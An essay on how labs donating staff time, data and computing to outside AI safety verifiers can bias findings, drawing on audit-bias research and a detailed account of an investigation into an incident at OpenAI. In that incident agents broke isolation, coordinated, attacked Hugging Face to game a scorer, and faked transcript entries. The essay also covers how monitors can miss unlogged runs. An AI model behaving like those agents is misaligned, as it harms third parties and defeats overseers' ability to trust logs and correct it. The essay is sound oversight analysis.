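# Conflicts of interest when AI labs donate staff time to external safety verification

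## What donated staff time is and how it can bias safety verification

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called developers or labs, make claims about safety. They may say that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon, or that software monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. The public can rarely check these claims because the evidence consists of internal logs, unpublished test results and what employees know. Developers therefore give access to some outside organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models. An organisation that does this work is a verifier, whether it calls itself an auditor, an evaluator or an assessor.

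Donated staff time is working hours that a developer pays for and gives free of charge to a verifier's work. It is a type of in-kind contribution, meaning help given as labour, computing credits or services instead of money. Verifiers want this help because they are short of people who understand AI systems, but the donated staff draw their salaries from the company under review. This could compromise the verifier's independence, meaning its freedom from ties that could sway its judgement or reasonably seem to. Without independence, a verifier's report has little value. The concern with how ties appear comes from financial auditing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) quotes a US standard from 2000 under which an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality.

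Demand for verifiers is about to jump because AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### The forms it takes

A developer's employee can end up working for a verifier in several ways, and they differ mostly in what the employee gets to decide.

| Form | What the employee does | What the employee ends up deciding |
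| --- | --- | --- |
| Secondment | Joins the verifier's team for a while, keeping the old job to return to | Potentially anything the team discusses, including the wording of findings |
| Data help | Runs queries, exports records, cleans them | Which records count and which drop out as errors |
| Test design | Suggests scenarios, writes tasks, drafts scoring rules | What the tests are able to detect |
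| Volunteering | Any of the above, in the employee's own unpaid hours | The same things, possibly with no agreement on paper |

Volunteering is a borderline case. The developer doesn't pay for those hours, so strictly the employee is the donor. But the volunteer still has the same manager and owns the same shares, so it makes sense to treat the conflict as the same one, even though the developer may not know about the work.

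Searches found no announced programme of seconded or loaned lab staff as of December 2026, though a small arrangement could easily exist under another label, such as in-kind or pro bono help. The closest recorded case is an advisory role. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on the advisory board of SaferAI and gives input on its method for rating AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI has not confirmed this on its own site. The essay also reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, so the tie has not prevented criticism. But the lowered scores don't show what the scores would have been if no lab employee had advised on the method.

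Outside evaluators can also work inside labs. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask every frontier company to host independent evaluators. Unlike staff whom a lab donates to a verifier, who answer to the lab, these evaluators work at the lab but answer to someone else.

Unlike all of these, answering a verifier's questions is necessary in every audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, notes in its report on third-party assessments that an outsider rerunning a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and documentation down to the exact prompts and scoring rubrics. Only the developer's staff have these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends that companies have set points in an audit to correct factual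 errors in the draft, add context and reply to preliminary conclusions, with the replies on record. It reserves for the auditor the choice of metrics, the methods for drawing out a model's abilities and the criteria for success or failure.

A lab employee who explains that the monitoring software skips agent runs shorter than one minute is giving the verifier information, but an employee who decides that the short runs don't matter is making a judgement that belongs to the verifier. Helping with data involves both. Somebody has to turn a request like "show us the agent runs" into a database query, and that takes a dozen small decisions that look clerical but can be judgements about what the verifier needs to see.

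### A hypothetical loan of two engineers

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses AI agents internally to write code and run experiments. A second AI model, the monitor, reads what the agents do and flags suspicious actions to a human. The developer claims that the monitor covers every internal agent run and catches at least 95% of attempted sabotage. A verifier with a small team agrees to check both claims, and the developer lends it two engineers for three months on full salary. One, the logs engineer, knows the company's databases and pulls the records. The other, the monitor engineer, helped build the monitor and now helps the verifier write test attacks against it.

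The coverage claim can be wrong if the logs engineer pulls the runs from the monitor's own database, which is the obvious place to look. Suppose the agents made 10,000 runs last month and the monitor covered 9,200 of them. The database would contain only those 9,200 runs, so coverage would appear to be 100% when it was actually 92%. To find the gap, someone would have to count the runs from another source, such as the billing records for computing time, and the verifier may not know these records exist.

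For the sabotage claim, suppose the team writes 200 test attacks and the monitor catches 180, or 90%, so the claim fails. The monitor engineer then argues that 40 of the attacks are unrealistic. The monitor missed 15 of those 40, so without them it has caught 155 out of 160, or 97%, and the claim passes. The engineer may well be right about the 40 attacks. The situation is hard because the verifier needs this kind of expert advice but is getting it from someone with a reason to prefer one answer.

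### How the help can change a finding

The monitor engineer is engaged in self-review, which means checking one's own work or one's employer's. This goes wrong even when the engineer acts in good faith. The engineer has spent months imagining ways an agent could misbehave and building defences against them. When the verifier asks for test attacks, the engineer will think of the same ones, and the monitor will catch them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find errors in the original implementation or scoring. The person who wrote the scoring is badly placed to find those errors. The engineer may also have past decisions to defend. Moore and colleagues suggest that auditors become compromised gradually. An auditor lets a borderline practice through in the first year, excuses something slightly worse in the second to stay consistent, and by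 the fourth is helping to hide both. An engineer who agreed last spring to leave some runs unmonitored is under similar but weaker pressure to defend that choice.

A lent engineer also depends on the developer for salary, promotion and equity. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI experts hold shares in these companies and can't easily sell them at short notice while the companies remain private. The developer can also fire the engineer. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust", and the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the alleged breach was sharing confidential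 information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three had been involved in investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute bears on staff loans because a lent engineer's job is to pass confidential information to an outside safety organisation, and the engineer would want to be very sure what they are permitted to share.

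Familiarity can bias the verifier's own staff. After three months in the same room as the lab's staff, a verifier who writes that the log data was misleading is writing about a colleague. Moore and colleagues consider moving staff between auditor and client about the most effective way to build a common identity, and they cite several studies in which audit decisions got worse as the relationship grew longer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by some researchers that regulators rotate auditors among AI companies to limit this familiarity, which a loan of staff tends to increase.

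The developer can also withdraw the staff it lends. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that outside testing across the field already depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may suspect that continued access depends on favourable findings even when payment does not. Donated staff can deepen this dependence through ordinary scheduling. If the engineer who handles the logs has written all the scripts and the developer recalls that engineer in week nine for a product launch, the verifier is left with half a dataset and a deadline to meet. A verifier who foresees this has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer from the early weeks, even if the developer never makes a threat.

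Donated staff time can also bias verification more subtly, by affecting what the verifier examines. Ziosi and colleagues review studies of early AI audits and find that many "external" ones were hybrids in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and sometimes could veto publication. Such conditions can also favour quick quantitative methods over slow investigation. Lent engineers can have the same influence without formal power over scope, because the data they know how to fetch is what arrives on time. This matters because scope can determine the result. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the Hugging Face incident arose long before the final version of the model, so even an honest test of only that version could not have caught it.

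Finally, the monitor engineer returns to the developer remembering the test attacks. The next version of the monitor will probably catch those attacks whether or not it has improved at catching others, so the next audit would overstate its progress. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest planting "canary" data in test sets so that auditors can later detect whether a model has trained on them, but this doesn't address what an engineer remembers. Leaks can also hurt competitors. METR tests unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and any verifier with several clients holds secrets that an engineer on loan from one of them should not see. Sharing an office or a chat channel might be enough to expose those secrets. A competitor that fears leaks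 will share less with the verifier, which also affects the findings.

### Evidence that the bias is unintended

Most of these routes don't require dishonesty, and a fair amount of psychological research supports this. Moore and colleagues call the process "moral seduction" and argue that most professionals with a conflict of interest never choose to cheat. Pressure to slant their conclusions builds up gradually, and they judge welcome evidence less critically than unwelcome evidence while still believing they are impartial. Moore and colleagues quote an accountants' representative who told US regulators in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Their point is that he may have meant it. Regulators who look for an incriminating memo will therefore usually find none, because nobody set out to slant the conclusions.

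That 2006 paper is theoretical and relies on experiments by others. Three of its four authors later tested the theory directly in three experiments, which they report in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010).

In the first, 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. (Nine later withdrew their responses.) Half were told that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Everything else was the same. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor, a statistically significant difference (p = .037). Their own valuations also leaned towards the company, but not significantly.

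Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the manipulation was tiny. It was a line on paper about an imaginary employer, with no money, boss or colleagues involved. The participants also had good reason to be on guard, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

For the second experiment, held in a laboratory, the researchers put 112 members of the public, mostly young adults, in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent advising each. After giving their advice, the agents wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenters would see. They earned a bonus if it came close to the figure from a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and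 buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents knew their role had affected them but badly misjudged how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

This experiment is relevant to donated staff time because it varied how agents were paid. Some earned a flat $9, others a share of their side's gains, and others a small sum plus the hope of future business from their client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. Agents on a flat fee gained nothing from favouring their side but favoured it anyway. A third experiment, with another 112 people and flat fees for every agent, varied how well agent and client knew each other. The bias appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients were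 somewhat less biased, but the difference was not significant (p = .11).

One could read this as evidence that being on a side matters and friendship hardly does, but the evidence is too weak to say the same of money. The stakes were a few dollars, the 56 agents were split over three pay schemes, and an engineer's shares in a frontier lab may be worth more than a house. The safer conclusion is that removing the financial stake would not be enough to prevent bias. An engineer with no equity who has spent a year explaining to colleagues why the monitor works is in much the same position as a flat-fee agent who has just argued the seller's case.

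The experiments also count against one part of the theory. Moore and colleagues argue that people will more readily approve somebody else's slanted proposal than make one themselves, which would be a problem for a verifier who approves a lent engineer's list of tests. The first experiment tested this by having some auditors work out their own answer before judging the company's and others afterwards. The order made no detectable difference. It may still be good practice for a verifier to draft its own tests before seeing the engineer's, but this study provides no evidence that doing so would help much.

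How far results about accountants apply to AI evaluators is open to dispute, and no one has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. The results are also disputed within accounting. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson replied to the 2006 paper that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data before acting. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson had a point about the field data, since Moore and colleagues concede that studies disagree on whether consulting fees bias real audits. But the laboratory evidence does establish that people who sincerely want to be accurate, and are offered a bonus for accuracy, can remain biased toward a side they have taken, so an engineer's assurance of neutrality is weak evidence. Disclosing the conflict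 may not remove the bias. According to an abstract posted by Decision Science News, an experiment by Cain, Moore and Loewenstein found that disclosure can increase advisers' bias because they feel licensed to push harder.

### Why a verifier might accept the help anyway

Few people outside the labs can do safety verification. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), "most frontier AI safety expertise resides inside the companies building the models." *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warned that there could be too few evaluators who are both qualified and strictly independent to meet demand. Lower standards of independence would bring in more evaluators but might make audits less effective.

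Some of those who argue that outside experts are scarce have an interest in saying so. NTIA relied on a comment from Anthropic for its claim that talent is concentrated, and the Frontier Model Forum, which also describes suitable outside experts as scarce, represents developers. Accounting firms used to make a similar argument to defend their consulting business, saying that an auditor with deep ties to a client understands its books better, as Moore and colleagues recall. But researchers with no lab to defend agree that there is a shortage. Ziosi and colleagues find that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous external evaluations, and the year-end deadline for hiring auditors can only make the shortage worse.

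Another argument for accepting donated staff is that they can know things no outsider could, however skilled. Apollo Research stresses that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself, including whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments, which is the coverage claim in the hypothetical case. An excellent outside engineer might spend the full three months on the monitor's database without learning that 800 runs never reached it, while the logs engineer could mention it on the first morning. The same knowledge would let an insider hide the gap, but a verifier that refuses all inside help loses the chance that an insider will reveal it.

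These arguments are strongest for the logs engineer. The verifier can't buy that engineer's knowledge of the company's systems elsewhere, and it can partly check the engineer's work by counting runs from a second source. The arguments are weaker for the monitor engineer, because some people outside the developer also have the rare skill of writing attacks on AI systems. The verifier could ask the monitor engineer how the monitor works and where it has failed before, and still decide for itself which 40 attacks to throw out.

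Brundage and colleagues propose a related compromise for people who have recently left a lab. If a long wait between jobs would leave too few experts, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task, but never as lead auditors, and the exception to the normal rules would have to be justified and prominently disclosed. They warn that the lead auditor might become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. A current employee on loan is a harder case, because a former employee may still own shares in the lab but no longer has a manager there.

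## METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, done with OpenAI's resources

The best-documented AI case of a verifier relying on a developer's resources is an inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit, ran it with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym, and about 1,200 of them got around the isolation between them and began trading messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

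OpenAI provided the premises, the data, the AI that read most of the data and the people who could explain it, and it had a say in the final text. No OpenAI employee joined the investigating team, so this was not a secondment. The main record is the investigators' own 91-page report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is unusually open about OpenAI's help.

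### Six days on site

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate this kind of incident, and the next day it had an agreement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was on contract to METR. The plan was to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After the team pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

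OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later, which is probably why Fortune (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, most of them about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

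The agreement excluded all other questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The last exclusion was significant because, according to The Decoder, METR wanted investigations of serious incidents to focus on the agents' "motives" and on how training and deployment had produced them. The team also couldn't examine the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

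Within this scope, the team had substantial access. The agents had used part of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, as a message board, and the team received about 1.2 million entries from that board. It also received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, which OpenAI called the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM, and that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could therefore read what HPIM had done but couldn't, for example, give it a solvable task and see whether it still cheated.

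AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take a fast reader about 25 years of full-time work. The team ran the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often with each agent managing a tree of others. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the humans could only spot-check.

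### What OpenAI supplied

| Contribution | Documented by Wijk and colleagues | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | About $400,000 of free credits for using GPT-5.6 Sol; a speed limit raised from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute; versions of Sol without the usual filters on hacking topics | The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price |
| Data | The message board entries and transcripts, assembled in several batches | The staff hours needed to find and export them |
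| Explanations | Conversations with nine researchers "in some depth" | How long these took, and what managers had told the nine beforehand |
| Checks | A larger rerun of one METR estimate; exact times for 20 agent actions; help examining 18.8 million further entries | The hours involved, and how much of the work staff delegated to AI |
| Editing | Four rounds of feedback or redactions in August | How many people reviewed each draft, and from which departments |

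The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents, so the team investigated the incident with copies of a model used in the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), an article on California's bill to certify independent verifiers, understates this connection by describing the credits as paying for a model from the same family as one in the attack.

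The record does not include how many hours OpenAI staff spent on the investigation. If each of the nine researchers gave an hour or two, the conversations alone took 9 to 18 hours, and preparing three batches of transcripts may well have taken longer, but these are guesses. The record does show that OpenAI employees did work the investigation needed, which counts as donated staff time even though none of them moved to METR.

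### Whether the data could have misled METR

The first 285 or so transcripts came from a keyword search that OpenAI designed around steps in the intrusion. This was a reasonable way to find attackers quickly, but METR could not tell how many the search had missed.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could identify which agent wrote only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for any ExploitGym agent that had accessed the message board during the incident. When the team repeated its test on the full collection, it found the exact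 action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more.

A second count like this would have exposed the unmonitored runs in the hypothetical case. OpenAI also supplied the board entries, which weakens the test. Still, to hide an agent from it, someone would have had to remove the agent's transcript, its messages and probably other agents' replies to it, and nothing suggests that anyone did. The test is weaker for agents that attacked without using the main board, since they would have left no messages there.

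The team did not learn until its third visit that agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while another ran. It found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of it small-scale testing. A report based on the original two days, with data still missing, would probably have left this out.

METR had some leverage. On 3 August it asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if it could publish a description of the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying the full request would take much more time. Nine days later, after a draft included a warning that the transcripts held a minority of the attack activity, OpenAI offered a fuller set. The prospect of a published caveat may have helped, but the busy staff may also have caught up with their work.

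Other contributions were easier to test. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. It then picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the true times, which mostly matched METR's estimates to within seconds or minutes. Because METR chose the actions and made its estimates first, OpenAI's staff had little opportunity to influence the result.

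OpenAI's staff had more room to affect the findings on the 18.8 million Artifactory entries outside the message board data. The team did not have its own copy of these entries. It examined them with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they contained no deliberate messages. An error in how that researcher retrieved the entries would have been hard to spot.

Only some of OpenAI's explanations had outside support. OpenAI told the team that it ended the review period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both fit this. OpenAI also said that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, when it wiped the earlier message board. The team saw only one transcript from that period, so it had to take OpenAI's word.

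The investigation's scope shaped the findings more than any of this. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained in certain cases to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why they followed instructions on the board so readily. Inside help is valuable because it produces leads like this, but the team couldn't pursue it because training was out of scope. The team could answer a question OpenAI added about ExploitGym, where an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended. That answer is useful, but readers learn more about how the test encouraged cheating than about how OpenAI's training did. METR knew about this imbalance and disclosed the exclusions, but it couldn't correct for them.

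### A participant as research assistant

GPT-5.6 Sol was a harder problem than the data. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change an innocuous label. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second AI analyst, sent to review the episode, suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

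The investigators caught that error and several others, including an early chart that left out a large amount of data, but they expect they missed more. They also couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them, since copies of it had cooperated with other agents in the attack.

The finding most exposed to this problem is that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, as opposed to fooling the automated scorer. It rests largely on Sol's scan of the transcripts, which found only a few weak examples, but Sol would also have reported few if it were inclined to excuse such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers gave them the same impression, and that OpenAI's own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far. But the model, the researchers and the monitoring all came from OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The finding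 may well be right, but METR would have struggled to notice if it were wrong.

The evidence of large-scale coordination is stronger, because it is based on tens of thousands of messages that agents actually sent, many of which the investigators read themselves, and because it embarrasses the company that supplied the tool.

An obvious safeguard would have been to repeat the most important scans with another developer's model. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether that was possible. OpenAI might have refused to send an unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor's servers, but a model with downloadable weights could have run on OpenAI's own machines.

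### OpenAI's say over the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The team quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so many of the others are paraphrased there. OpenAI also removed details of how HPIM was trained. To guard against abuse, the two sides agreed on wording to mark redactions, and the cover carries a statement that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

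That safeguard covers missing facts, but not the changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" that the team made after OpenAI's feedback, and readers can't see what the earlier drafts emphasised. METR didn't see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication, although the outside assessment had informed that report.

Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that their work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Brundage and colleagues warn about this dependence on continued access, and here METR itself confirms it. The dependence would have existed even if METR had paid for every token.

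### Why METR accepted the help, and the criticism

METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments but to accept free credits. Its reasons for using OpenAI's resources in this inquiry were mostly practical. The team considered an investigation of this size completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and it needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had put the data together. Wijk and colleagues also think it is very valuable for outsiders to get involved early, while a company is still working out what happened, and they hoped to set a precedent. Platformer points out that nothing required OpenAI to publish this much detail or to let the researchers in. Refusing OpenAI's conditions might have meant no outside report at all.

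Stan stresses that OpenAI paid for the inquiry into its own agents. Readers should know this, but the payment seems to be a lesser problem than the use of OpenAI's own model. METR could spend the credits only on the investigation, so they were not ordinary income. Sol would have made the same mistakes if METR had bought the credits at full price. OpenAI could instead have paid for METR to use another developer's model, which would have reduced the bias but kept the financial tie.

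Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, treats the episode as a failed test of the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI. That goes somewhat too far, since the AI analysts helped uncover the faked transcript entries. But they did so only after humans followed up on an earlier scan that had missed the entries, so the episode gives little support for leaving such work to AI alone.

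Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, made the criticism that best fits the record. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR as partners. Such a body could have asked about training or about the weeks before and after the attack, which no rule about credits or redactions would have made possible.

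### The March 2026 pilot at Anthropic

METR had worked inside a developer once before, in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and the OpenAI inquiry as the second. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to systems, staff and documents much as an employee would.

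The two projects took similar amounts of labour. The pilot took one person three weeks, or about 15 working days, and the OpenAI investigation took three people six days, or 18 working days, plus writing done off site. But the pilot was a planned trial of a single system, while the OpenAI team arrived in the middle of an emergency and had to work out on the spot what data to ask for. The three investigators could question each other's impressions, whereas a lone evaluator has less protection against coming to see things as the host's staff do, and three unbroken weeks give more time for that to happen.

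Charnock and colleagues criticise both engagements as too small, too short and too narrow, and recommend continuous assessments instead. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. METR depended so heavily on Sol because it was short of time. Longer stays would ease that shortage, but evaluators would also rely on the same employees for months instead of days to explain what they see.

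## OpenAI's embedded assessments and the use of its staff as sources

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators deeper access than METR had received that summer. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which he considered key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

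Lab employees learn much of what they know from one another, by reading old chat threads, sitting in on meetings and asking whoever wrote a test why it skips certain cases. An evaluator with the same access would use a lot of the developer's staff time, in small amounts that nobody records. The programme OpenAI announced in November gives evaluators some of this access, under rules about who may talk to them and what they may publish.

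### From the pledges to four agreements

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors' work, including time to fix findings before publication. Delaying publication makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding such as "the company's tests miss deception", unless the eventual report also describes the tests as they were before the fix.

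Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

OpenAI then announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, presenting them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI did so without mentioning Altman's pledge. Besides Apollo and METR, OpenAI chose Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

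| Verifier | What it examines | Main access | Staff, time and output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems, researchers who give context | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Interpretability researchers; findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some published |
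| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, monitoring records | An alignment assessment, then a test of OpenAI's monitors that the two sides have agreed only preliminarily |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |

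If all six people are there full time, Apollo's project comes to roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 on site for the summer's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

METR was frustrated in the summer that its agreement with OpenAI excluded training, and its new scope partly fills that gap. METR can now run saved versions of the model from different points in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage is a likely place for a habit of cheating to start. According to OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, METR can also set its own priorities within the run. This first phase does not cover other training runs.

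Goodfire differs from the other assessors because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may be very useful, but if Goodfire helps OpenAI debug a training run and later publishes a view on how well the run went, it will be reviewing its own work.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI makes in-kind contributions by covering the computing costs and supplying devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who comes on site and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish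 what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because an internal model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the public would not learn of it from the report. However, the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone outside the company's management would read them.

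### Where OpenAI's employees come in

Under the four agreements, OpenAI employees act as sources for the verifiers, but none joins a verifier's team. In its announcement, OpenAI offers assessors discussions with "the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", depending on what each evaluation needs, and promises Apollo "researchers who can provide context". OpenAI staff must also choose the model versions, export the records, answer access requests and check drafts for confidential material. All of these hours are donated staff time under the definition used here.

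A briefing involves OpenAI less in the verifier's work than a loaned engineer does, because the verifier still makes every decision about tests and wording. But if OpenAI chooses who gives the briefing, it can create a favourable picture without anyone saying anything false, by sending people who know the parts that work.

OpenAI picks the employees who serve as sources, at least for Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a list of approved employees. If someone not on the list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

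There are decent reasons for such a list, since a frontier lab has secrets worth billions and a new hire may not know which of them an outsider can hear. But the list also prevents the chance conversations that outsiders go inside a company to have. In the hypothetical case of the unmonitored agent runs, the logs engineer might mention over coffee that 800 runs never reach the monitor. Under Apollo's rules, that could happen only if the engineer were already on the list or Apollo knew enough to ask for the engineer by name.

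### How a finding passes through Apollo's rules

Apollo plans to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. One public report will cover the first claim, and a second will cover the other three.

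Mowshowitz quotes the publication rules from Apollo's thread. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it on the record as a company) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

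Suppose an approved engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that, for ten days last spring, a flawed automated scorer gave higher marks to agents that finished their tasks faster by switching off a logging tool. If this is true, training did reward a kind of subversion and the first of the four claims is false, but at this point Apollo has only a lead and can't publish it.

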